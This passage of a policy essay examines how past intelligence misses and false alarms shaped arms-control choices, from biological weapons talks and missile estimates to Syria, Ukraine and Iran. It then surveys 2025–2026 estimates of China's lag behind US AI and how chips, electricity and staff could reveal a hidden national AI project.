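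The Soviet program therefore supported arguments on both sides, and the United States had other reasons for its position. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), which Mahley read to the negotiators, he estimated that the United States had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and objected that visits would put company secrets at risk. Some delegations also wanted to end the export controls that the United States used to keep equipment away from suspected weapons programs. Mahley had told the House hearing that the required declarations, read together, could show an enemy which germs the United States was preparing to defend against, and so which ones it was not.

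The United States had more secret work in that field than the negotiators knew. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon planned to make a genetically altered strain of anthrax. Officials considered both projects defensive, but under a protocol they might have had to explain them to foreigners.

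American negotiators had also helped to remove verification from the convention in 1971, long before anyone in Washington knew about Biopreparat. Lacey testified that earlier administrations had also doubted that any protocol could make the treaty verifiable. The discovery of Biopreparat gave officials a better reason for a position they already held. Even so, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the decision to reject the protocol "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments."

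### The Rumsfeld Commission

In 1995 US intelligence agencies estimated that for the next fifteen years no country beyond the established nuclear powers would have a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. The estimate undercut Republicans in Congress who wanted a national missile defense, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 did not allow. *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* (Spencer 1999), an advocacy paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists the complaints that the estimators had left out Alaska and Hawaii, played down foreign help to missile programs, and assumed that flight tests would normally give at least five years' warning before a country deployed a missile.

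Congress arranged two outside reviews. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, led one. PBS reported that in December 1996 he backed the estimate's main judgment, finding a strong technical case that no such missile would appear from the developing world before 2010. His panel criticized parts of the estimate but, according to the Arms Control Association, rejected the charge that politics had shaped it. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary who would later hold the post again, led the other review. *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, a critique by Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, points out that Republicans named six of its nine members, breaking with the custom of dividing seats in proportion to the parties.

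The members were nonetheless unanimous. The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report* (1998) said that any country with a well-developed industry based on the Soviet Scud, a short-range missile, could fly an intercontinental missile within about five years of deciding to. The United States might not learn of the decision for several of those years, so it might have "little or no warning." As evidence, the members had found that estimates limited to known facts lagged behind the actual programs by two to eight years and sometimes missed programs completely. North Korea had deployed its medium-range No Dong missile, after what seemed to be a single successful test, long before the US government recognized that it had.

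As a remedy, the commissioners proposed that analysts extrapolate beyond what the hard evidence "unequivocally supports." This comes close to lowering the threshold for a warning, and four years later analysts reasoned in much the same way about Iraqi weapons.

The military was not persuaded at first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies* quotes a letter of August 24, 1998, in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the chiefs remained confident of getting the necessary warning. A week later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1. It failed to put its satellite into orbit, but the third stage surprised American intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Missile Threat to U.S. ‘Serious,’ Report Warns* observed at the time that the agencies' next full estimate, in 1999, followed Rumsfeld's lead. According to Thielmann, its drafters began to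 count a missile as a threat from its first flight test, instead of waiting until a military unit could use it. They also gave more prominence to what a country could do than to what it was likely to do, a distinction that readers of the earlier missile gap estimates had also missed.

By the summer of 2003, Thielmann notes, none of the countries the commission worried about had flown a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one. The United States had already left the ABM Treaty. North Korea first flew an intercontinental missile in July 2017, seven years after the period covered by the 1995 estimate ended, so the forecast that critics had attacked turned out to be right. The agencies were less accurate closer to the event. Good Authority cites a newspaper report that they told President Trump he had at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could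 hit an American city, although much older warnings had been about right on the date.

Congressional pressure changed how analysts worked, but there is little evidence that memories of an earlier missed threat started the process. Congress ordered the review because many members disliked the forecast, and the most embarrassing surprises, India's nuclear tests of May 1998 and the North Korean launch, came later.

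### Satellites and SALT I

After the missile gap proved to be an error, American leaders came to trust photographs taken from space more, rather than doubting everything their agencies told them about Soviet missiles. In March 1967 President Lyndon Johnson told a group of educators in Nashville that the knowledge gained from space photography was worth ten times what the whole space program had cost. He said the government now knew how many missiles the enemy had, that its earlier guesses had been far off, and that the United States had been building things it did not need to build. Johnson asked the group not to quote him and was not promoting a treaty at the time, so his remarks are good evidence that the memory of the error had shaped what he believed.

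In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements (SALT I), which consisted of the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. The agreements provided for no inspectors. Each side would check the other with its own "national technical means", such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's or conceal its forces from them. The negotiators chose limits that satellites could check. They froze the number of silos, which don't move, and submarine launch tubes, which are hard to hide during construction, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

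This arrangement also meant that the agencies no longer had to make the long-range forecasts they had gotten so wrong in the 1960s. The agreement set the future limit, and the satellites only had to show whether the Soviets had exceeded it. When American analysts later saw silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases, US officials raised the matter in a joint commission the two governments set up for such questions. Soviet officials replied that the silos were for launch control, and the Americans eventually agreed.

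American leaders relied on satellites partly because the Soviet government had refused extensive inspections for decades, so the alternative was probably no agreement. But they could have chosen no agreement, and a government that remembered only the false alarm might have done so. The officials who made the mistake had also seen Corona and its successors correct it, which gave them a specific reason to think that the next count would be better.

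### A Syrian reactor and a Syrian gas attack

In the spring of 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite pictures but could not tell what it was. The photographs showed a nuclear reactor of the type North Korea had used to make plutonium. CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that the agencies had high confidence it was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium and no work on a weapon.

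The judgment followed the agencies' rules for stating confidence. But the building seemed unsuited to generating electricity or to research, so making plutonium for weapons was the obvious explanation. A few years earlier, analysts had filled similar gaps in the evidence on Iraq with plausible assumptions. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he refused, telling Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his intelligence agencies stood up and said it was a weapons program. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building in September. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

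Vice President Dick Cheney, who had wanted the United States to strike the Syrian reactor, wrote afterwards that the bad intelligence on Iraq had made his colleagues reluctant. His word alone would be weak evidence, since he was explaining why he lost the argument, but Bush's own account supports it. Bush had gone to war in Iraq on a plausible case, but he now required proof before striking, even though Israel and his vice president wanted him to act. He had other reasons to hold back, since American troops were still fighting in Iraq and officials feared a wider war. The mistake over Iraq had raised the proof he required before using force, but it had not reduced his belief in what the agencies told him, and he never doubted that the reactor was real.

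On August 29, 2013, the British Parliament debated military action against Syria, eight days after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The government published a short letter in which the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian regime was responsible. The letter was much more modest than the September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons, and in it the chairman admitted that the committee did not fully understand why the regime would have launched such an attack then. Prime Minister David Cameron told the House of Commons that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion. He asked members to support military action in principle, subject to a second vote, and lost by 285 to 272.

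In the 2013 Commons debate on striking Syria, speaker after speaker mentioned the 2003 Iraq war, which gives some support to the view of many people that the false alarm about Iraq's weapons led Parliament to vote no. But members also remembered that the war had gone badly, and a member who fully believed the intelligence on Syria could still vote no for that reason. Several opponents accepted that the Syrian regime was guilty and asked what a few days of missile strikes would achieve. The Labour opposition wanted "compelling evidence" and a report from UN inspectors first, and it also disliked giving Cameron a victory.

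In mid-September the inspectors confirmed that someone had used sarin on a large scale. If doubt about the intelligence had been the main obstacle, the government might have returned to Parliament. By then, however, Russia and the United States had agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, so there was no second vote to show which memory mattered more.

### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

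From the autumn of 2021, American and British officials warned their allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and made an unusual amount of the intelligence public. Several governments doubted them until the attack began on February 24, 2022. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv that morning and had to leave by road. Two weeks later, General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that the Americans had predicted an attack, while French services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options.

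People still remembered Iraq when the United States warned that Russia would invade Ukraine. A week before the invasion, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council he knew that some people were recalling earlier intelligence that had not held up. When an American spokesman announced, without offering evidence, that Russia was planning a staged video as a pretext, a reporter brought up Iraq's weapons and the assurances that Kabul would not fall to the Taliban.

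General Burkhard, however, did not mention Iraq in his explanation. The French had seen the same troops massing on the border and reasoned that a sensible leader would not send them across. Sherman Kent's estimators made the same mistake about Khrushchev and Cuba in 1962. The Iraq explanation also doesn't fit well with which governments believed the warning. Britain had made the same error as the United States in 2002 and still believed the warning in 2022, probably because it had seen the underlying intelligence and helped to collect it. Poland and the Baltic states had supported the Iraq war, and their longer experience of Russia made them readier to believe it would invade. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, played down the warnings partly to prevent panic and economic damage.

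Some doubters probably discounted the American reports because of the 2002 intelligence on Iraq. More certainly, Iraq gave them a respectable way to justify a conclusion they had based on their judgment of Russia.

### The search of the Yinhe

In July 1993 the United States told China that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents to Iran. China checked and denied it, and President Jiang Zemin gave his personal assurance. American warships followed the ship, and ports in the Persian Gulf would not let it dock, so it waited at sea for about three weeks. Saudi and Chinese officials finally searched it at the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts present, and found none of the chemicals. The United States declined to apologize, and its officials said they had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources.

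This episode is much better remembered in China than in the United States. Chinese officials and newspapers still cite it as proof that American accusations can be baseless and that Washington will not admit it. Many Chinese accounts add that the United States cut off the ship's satellite navigation signal and that China built its own system, BeiDou, as a result. The evidence for this is thin, and China had other military reasons to want such a system.

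The search may have influenced Chinese arms control policy. Sha Zukang, who represented China at Dammam, later led its delegation in the talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, which ended in 1996. China argued there against letting governments use their own intelligence to demand an inspection. It lost that point, but the treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of an executive council to approve each inspection. But China also had far fewer satellites and sensors than the United States, so it would have had reason to oppose the use of national intelligence even if nobody had stopped the *Yinhe*.

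The inspectors at Dammam could clear the *Yinhe* of the charge because a container ship is small enough to search completely, and the American government accepted the result. No team could search a whole country thoroughly enough to rule out a hidden biological laboratory or AI project. If the United States accused China of running a covert AI project, Chinese officials could cite the *Yinhe* in reply, whether or not the accusation was true.

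### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, testified that the agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. This was essentially the judgment the agencies had first published in 2007. She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, claiming that it was moving toward a bomb. When reporters reminded President Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he said that he did not care what she had said and that Iran had been very close to a bomb. Gabbard then said that journalists had taken her words out of context and that Iran could assemble a weapon within weeks or months if it chose to. On June 22 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

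When Trump rejected the intelligence assessment in 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb, people on both sides recalled Iraq. Critics saw another war over weapons that the evidence did not support. Trump had himself attacked the 2002 intelligence on Iraq while running for president, and in December 2016 his staff dismissed the CIA's findings on Russian interference in the election by noting that the same people had reported Iraqi weapons. If the memory of Iraq had determined his view of the agencies, he would have been slow to believe that Iran was close to a bomb, so he seems instead to have doubted them whenever they disagreed with him.

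The next dispute was over the damage. A first assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated, with low confidence, that the bombing had set the program back by only months, and it reached the press within days. Trump insisted that the bombs had obliterated the sites, and the CIA's director announced that rebuilding would take years. In August the defense secretary dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency without giving a detailed reason. Whatever the reason was, analysts who watched this would have learned that it was risky to contradict the president.

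The war also deprived outsiders of their best source of information on Iran's nuclear program. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and the agency could no longer verify Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms, by its own earlier estimate, of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. In November the agency's governing board demanded a full account. The IAEA (2026) responded with a report, made public in March 2026, on Iran's centrifuge inventories and the quantities and enrichment levels of its uranium.

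On February 28, 2026, before that report became public, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In March Gabbard told a Senate committee in written testimony that the strikes of June 2025 had destroyed Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it. She left out that passage when she read her statement aloud. The agencies had not exaggerated the threat, as the estimators of 2002 had, but their caution did not prevent a war.

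### Access after misses, disbelief after false alarms

After missing a weapons program, governments look for protection, which may or may not include inspections. The United States pressed for inspections in the nuclear case, where they posed little risk to its own plants and where a trace of enriched uranium can reveal that a building was used for illicit work. It refused them in the biological case, where visits would have exposed its drug companies and defense laboratories and might have found nothing even at a site that had made weapons. After the missile reviews, it left a treaty and built interceptors. The risk of opening its own facilities explains these choices better than the size of the intelligence failure does.

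False alarms changed belief less than one might expect. Bush believed in the Syrian reactor, and many members of Parliament believed that Syria had used sarin, but the standard of proof for military action had risen. The experiments with faulty alarms suggested that false alarms can also make people distrust an all-clear, but none of these cases clearly shows a government doing that. Trump's rejection of the all-clear on Iran looks similar, but he had a strong view of his own. In the case of SALT I, by contrast, a false alarm preceded the period of greatest trust in satellites. Unlike in the other cases, a new method had visibly corrected the old one.

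These cases also make the memory of past failures look more influential than it is. People remember these cases partly because somebody linked them to an earlier error, and nobody compiles the cases in which a government forgot a failure and carried on.

The record is clearer on how people use past intelligence misses in arguments. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on lessons from arms control for AI, describes how in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and no seismologist had derived either. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Opponents of a full ban could cite every conceivable way of hiding a test, including setting it off in a large cavity to muffle the shock. A past miss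 helps them argue that evasion is more than hypothetical, because it has happened before.

Daley expects the same dispute over limits on computing power and thinks it could reinforce itself. Fear of spying leads each state to restrict what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. He places large AI data centers between missile silos and biological laboratories, because they are easier to find than laboratories but still dual-use. The United States and China each have AI companies whose methods they want to protect, so their position resembles the American position in the biological talks more than in the nuclear talks. Discovering an intelligence miss might make either country want to inspect the other's data centers without making it more willing to accept inspectors in its own.

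## The public record so far of judging a rival's AI progress

Anyone can test most of China's best AI models, because Chinese companies usually release them as open-weight models that others can download, run and modify. Americans who judge Chinese AI therefore have better evidence than Western analysts had in the 1950s, when they could not run their own tests on a Soviet missile. Even so, many of these Americans were badly surprised in January 2025, and they still disagree about how far behind China is.

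### DeepSeek as a surprise

In 2021 a commission created by Congress and led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said that Chinese developers were about two years behind. The next month Schmidt put the American lead at two or three years. That December he told a television interviewer that China had caught up remarkably in six months, and he named the company DeepSeek.

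DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 works through a problem step by step before it answers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a catalog of the research group's work, includes an analysis from the end of January that found R1 rivaled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment. People were surprised by how good the model was, how little it seemed to cost and what chips DeepSeek had, but these reactions were not equally justified.

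The model's quality should have surprised people least. DeepSeek had published V3, the model it built R1 on, in December. V3 scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 129. If Schmidt meant in May 2024 that China would need two or three years to match the American models of that month, he was wrong, because DeepSeek matched them in about seven months. Those who concluded in January that China had caught up were wrong too. OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger successor to o1, a month before R1 came out, though it did not release the model until April. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from a firm that sells research on the AI industry, claims that no one used R1 for economically valuable work.

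The low cost was partly a misunderstanding. DeepSeek's paper on V3 arrived at the widely quoted figure of $6 million by multiplying 2.8 million hours of chip time by a rental price of $2 an hour. The paper stated that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. V3 did need little computing power. Epoch's researchers estimate that training it took about a sixth as many calculations as training OpenAI's GPT-4, which scores lower. But GPT-4 was almost two years older, and other developers had also learned to train models more cheaply in the meantime. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that January that DeepSeek's costs roughly fitted the existing trend. His company competes with DeepSeek and wanted stricter controls on chip exports.

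The chips were the only part of the story DeepSeek could hide. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. Alexandr Wang, whose company sold training data to American AI developers, claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not admit it. Nvidia, which wanted to keep its Chinese customers, described DeepSeek's computing power as fully compliant with the controls. Both numbers could be true, because DeepSeek could have owned many more chips than it used to train V3. The Cipher Brief reports that a House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had relied at least partly on restricted American chips, but no outsider has published a verified count.

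Overlooking DeepSeek's progress before R1 was a different kind of error from failing to find Iraq's uranium work before 1991. DeepSeek had not concealed the model, and anyone who tested V3 in December could have seen how strong it was. The episode is good evidence that experts can overlook what a rival publishes, but weak evidence about whether intelligence services could find a hidden project.

### How far behind China is

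Researchers usually state the gap in months, but they can define it in two ways. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* separates a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was as good as the follower is now, from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to match the leader's current best model. Analysts can measure only the backward-looking gap, and most published figures refer to it.

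In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The comparison is between open and closed models, but strong open models of that spring, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, came from Chinese companies. For each day, Epoch took the best open model so far and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because test scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from resampled results. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. Under the 5 percent rule, noisier scores make the gap look smaller, because it is harder to show that the leader is ahead.

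In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking. The institute estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best American models from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, which required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model from November 2025. The institute cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking skill that two American models made in April.

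That warning matters because a rival can match a fairly recent leading model and still be far behind the current leaders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Moonshot's Kimi K3, the next Chinese model to lead the open field. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, versus 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

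The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the American counterpart of the British institute, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and judged it about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds would be roughly 13 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

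Two figures published in October 2026 supported opposite conclusions. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a finding by Robert Lea, an investment analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only 3 percent (81.1 to 83.4) on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. Eleven days later, Epoch's researchers estimated the open models' gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

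| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, on an index of many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, in five subjects | 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Leading open and closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times, October 2026 | Best Chinese and American scores on LiveBench | 3 percent of the score |
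| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Leading open and closed models, on hacking | 6 to 7 months |

A 3 percent gap in test scores cannot be converted into a lead in months. Leading models all score near the top of an easy test, so small differences there can hide large ones elsewhere. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 44 and 78 percent on a task that required rewriting software in another programming language. An analyst who looked only at the science questions would think the two countries were almost level.

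The latest reporting suggests the gap may grow. In a late-November article, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) gives a figure of up to nine months and points to export controls and U.S. efforts to stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

### Why published models can mislead in both directions

All of these figures depend on what developers release. Epoch's researchers note that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. OpenAI did so with o3, and Anthropic at first kept Mythos from general release because of the model's hacking ability. When an American company is holding back a stronger model, the public comparison makes China look closer than it is.

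Chinese developers may do the same. Carlos Perez, an executive at the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. He offered no evidence of a stronger hidden model, and it is unclear why a company that wins customers through open releases would hold back its best work for long. But Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, says in the Freeman Spogli Institute's summer 2026 podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* that he expects Beijing eventually to worry about letting such capable models circulate. If China stopped releasing them, outsiders would lose most of the evidence they now rely on.

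A developer can also tune a model to do well on public tests without making it equally good at other work. DeepSeek's reported results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, put it level with models that were eight months old. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which did much worse than an older American model on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private.

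Other problems make Chinese models look worse than they are. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host the models so that their questions stay secret, and a poorly configured host can lower the scores. UK AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. Interconnects, a newsletter that covers open models, criticizes CAISI and Epoch for testing programming ability with a very basic set-up instead of the tools the models learned to use. It also objects that CAISI's result depends heavily on three tests. CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight, and two of them contain only one test each. Going by the nine benchmarks in CAISI's comparison, those two tests and the software-rewriting test would make up half of the total, and V4 Pro did badly on all three. In partial reply, CAISI states that it chose its tests before it saw the results.

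The private tests are better evidence than a developer's own scores because nobody could have trained for them. But they measure the released model in one set-up, and a state assessing what a rival could do in a crisis would also care about the best tools and any unreleased models.

### What the intelligence agencies say in public

US intelligence agencies publish a threat assessment each year. A section of the intelligence authorization act for 2021, cited in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), requires the assessment to cover threats in general, not AI in particular. Arab News' *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* quotes the 2025 judgment that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment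 of the U.S. Intelligence Community* announced the next edition on March 18, 2026. The agencies now call AI a defining technology of the century and China "the most capable competitor," according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

These judgments concern China's aims and its rank among competitors. The agencies were almost certain only about an ambition that the Chinese government had announced in 2017. None of the quoted statements gives the size of the American lead or a date by which China might close it. Officials give such numbers in interviews and speeches. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was willing to discuss AI "because we are in the lead," a claim that was also useful to him in the talks.

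Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 contains the closest thing in public to an order for regular estimates of foreign AI. CAISI says it has been instructed to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models and assess the capabilities of adversaries' systems. It tests products, which is easier than judging what a Chinese laboratory has not released. There are no public estimates of AI comparable to the declassified estimates of Soviet missiles, though intelligence agencies may well have written classified ones.

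Nobody can check the accuracy of an official American estimate of Chinese AI. Miller could tally nuclear predictions because the agencies had named a country, an event and a period of years. A public statement that China is a capable competitor includes no event or period. Unlike historians of the Cold War, future historians of AI will be able to run new tests on surviving copies of the open models. They will still need archives or defectors to learn what the laboratories kept secret.

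### A new missile gap?

Some analysts think Americans are repeating their mistake of the late 1950s, when they wrongly believed the Soviet Union led in missiles. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), a commentary by the engineer Christopher Mouton, lists an "artificial intelligence gap" among several modern fears about China. Mouton concedes that none of them is as absurd as the mine shaft gap that worries a general in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, but he objects that Americans treat every possible deficiency as a threat to survival without asking which ones matter. He wrote before DeepSeek became famous, and Chinese models have since come closer to American ones than many people expected.

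In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, makes a more detailed case from evidence available in 2026. She asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow its own AI development, and none had a clear answer. She argues that many Americans are still reacting to the shock of January 2025. Tests put China months behind, but people suspect the tests miss a hidden advantage, such as electricity or talent.

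As counterexamples, she notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She thinks people mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. The readers who treated an estimate of how many missiles Soviet factories could produce as a forecast made a similar mistake.

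The comparison is also limited because the bomber and missile gaps were false beliefs that the Soviet Union was moving ahead, whereas most people who worry about Chinese AI accept that the United States leads. They worry that the lead is short, and the measurements support them. In an essay that Qian quotes, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. By that reasoning, a government that believed it had a nine-month lead could pause for more than twice as long as one that believed it had a four-month lead, so a modest error in the estimate could decide whether a pause looked safe.

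People who think Americans underestimate China make an argument that the missile-gap comparison does not answer. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to the side that puts them to use faster. Benchmarks would not detect that advantage. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in 2025 that China was right behind the United States, and later that it would win the AI race. Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, wrote that Chinese progress cast further doubt on long-term US supremacy in AI.

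Nearly everyone who offers a number has something to gain from it. Huang wants to sell chips to China, and export controls look pointless if China is about to catch up anyway. On the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast, Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and claimed it could be about 18 if Chinese companies did not distill American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. He did not explain the 18-month figure, and his company wants both stricter export controls and action against distillation. Sasha Baker, who holds the same position at OpenAI, guessed about six months and said China would have very capable models even without distillation, which did not help her company's case. The laboratories know what their unreleased models can do, so they are the best-informed sources on the American side of the comparison, but they are also among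 those with the most to gain.

CAISI is part of the American government, which titled its AI plan "Winning the Race" and could benefit from either a reassuring or an alarming number. Its figure of eight months is fairly close to the strict version of Epoch's and to the upper end of the British institute's. Neither of those bodies is part of the American government, so the agreement gives CAISI's figure some support, but all three use overlapping tests and models, so their estimates are not fully independent.

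### Chinese judgments of American AI

Very little is public about how China judges American AI. China does not appear to have published any official estimate comparable even to the brief American threat assessments. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The figure apparently comes from a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that had appeared four days earlier. A reader who found both might think that Chinese and Western observers had reached the same conclusion independently.

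Chinese developers have been more modest than the newspaper. When DeepSeek released V4, it acknowledged trailing the leading American systems by about three to six months, a larger gap than CAISI had inferred from DeepSeek's own test scores. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that there was less than a 20 percent chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said at the same meeting that the gap might be widening. Both complained of a shortage of computing power, which they had reason to stress because they were competing for chips and investment. But Lin's forecast can be checked, unlike the official American statements, because it gives a probability and a deadline.

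Companies' public remarks do not show what Chinese intelligence tells the country's leaders. Soviet officials went on believing in a secret American germ weapons program after the United States had ended it. Chinese leaders could likewise be overestimating American AI, for example by assuming that the laboratories hold far stronger models in reserve than they do. They could also be underestimating it. Americans could not tell from public sources in either case.

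## Models of whether a hidden AI project would be found

Outsiders can measure Chinese AI only through the models that companies release, and a covert AI project would release nothing. A government looking for one would have to rely on physical traces and people who talk. Several research groups have estimated how well such a search would work. No government has tried the monitoring they propose, so their estimates are based on reasoning about chips, electricity and human behavior rather than on past searches.

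### What a hidden project would reveal

Monitors of an AI agreement would have to check that a state's declared data centers do only what the state claims, and that it has no hidden data centers or chips scattered over many small sites. Building a secret site and doing forbidden work at a declared one leave different traces.

A secret site needs chips, and few companies can make them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if developed soon. In a later post about cheating on such an agreement, a MIRI researcher writes that Nvidia designs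 most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could therefore count chips at each stage of production. The researcher concedes that China has a growing chip industry, and foreigners could count its output only if China let them into the factories.

The chips also need electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and roughly twice that with its share of the server and the cooling. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would use about 14 megawatts, which a large factory might also use. A cluster of 500,000 would use about 700 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station.

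A hidden project might also be found through its staff. The MIRI researcher puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and guesses that without the best 500, algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. An intelligence service could try to keep track of 500 people. The essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives reasons why a company might fail to keep a breakthrough secret: it may need customers to train its best models, foreign intelligence services would probably find out, and leaks become more likely as more employees know. These reasons apply less well to a government project, which has no customers and can punish people who talk.

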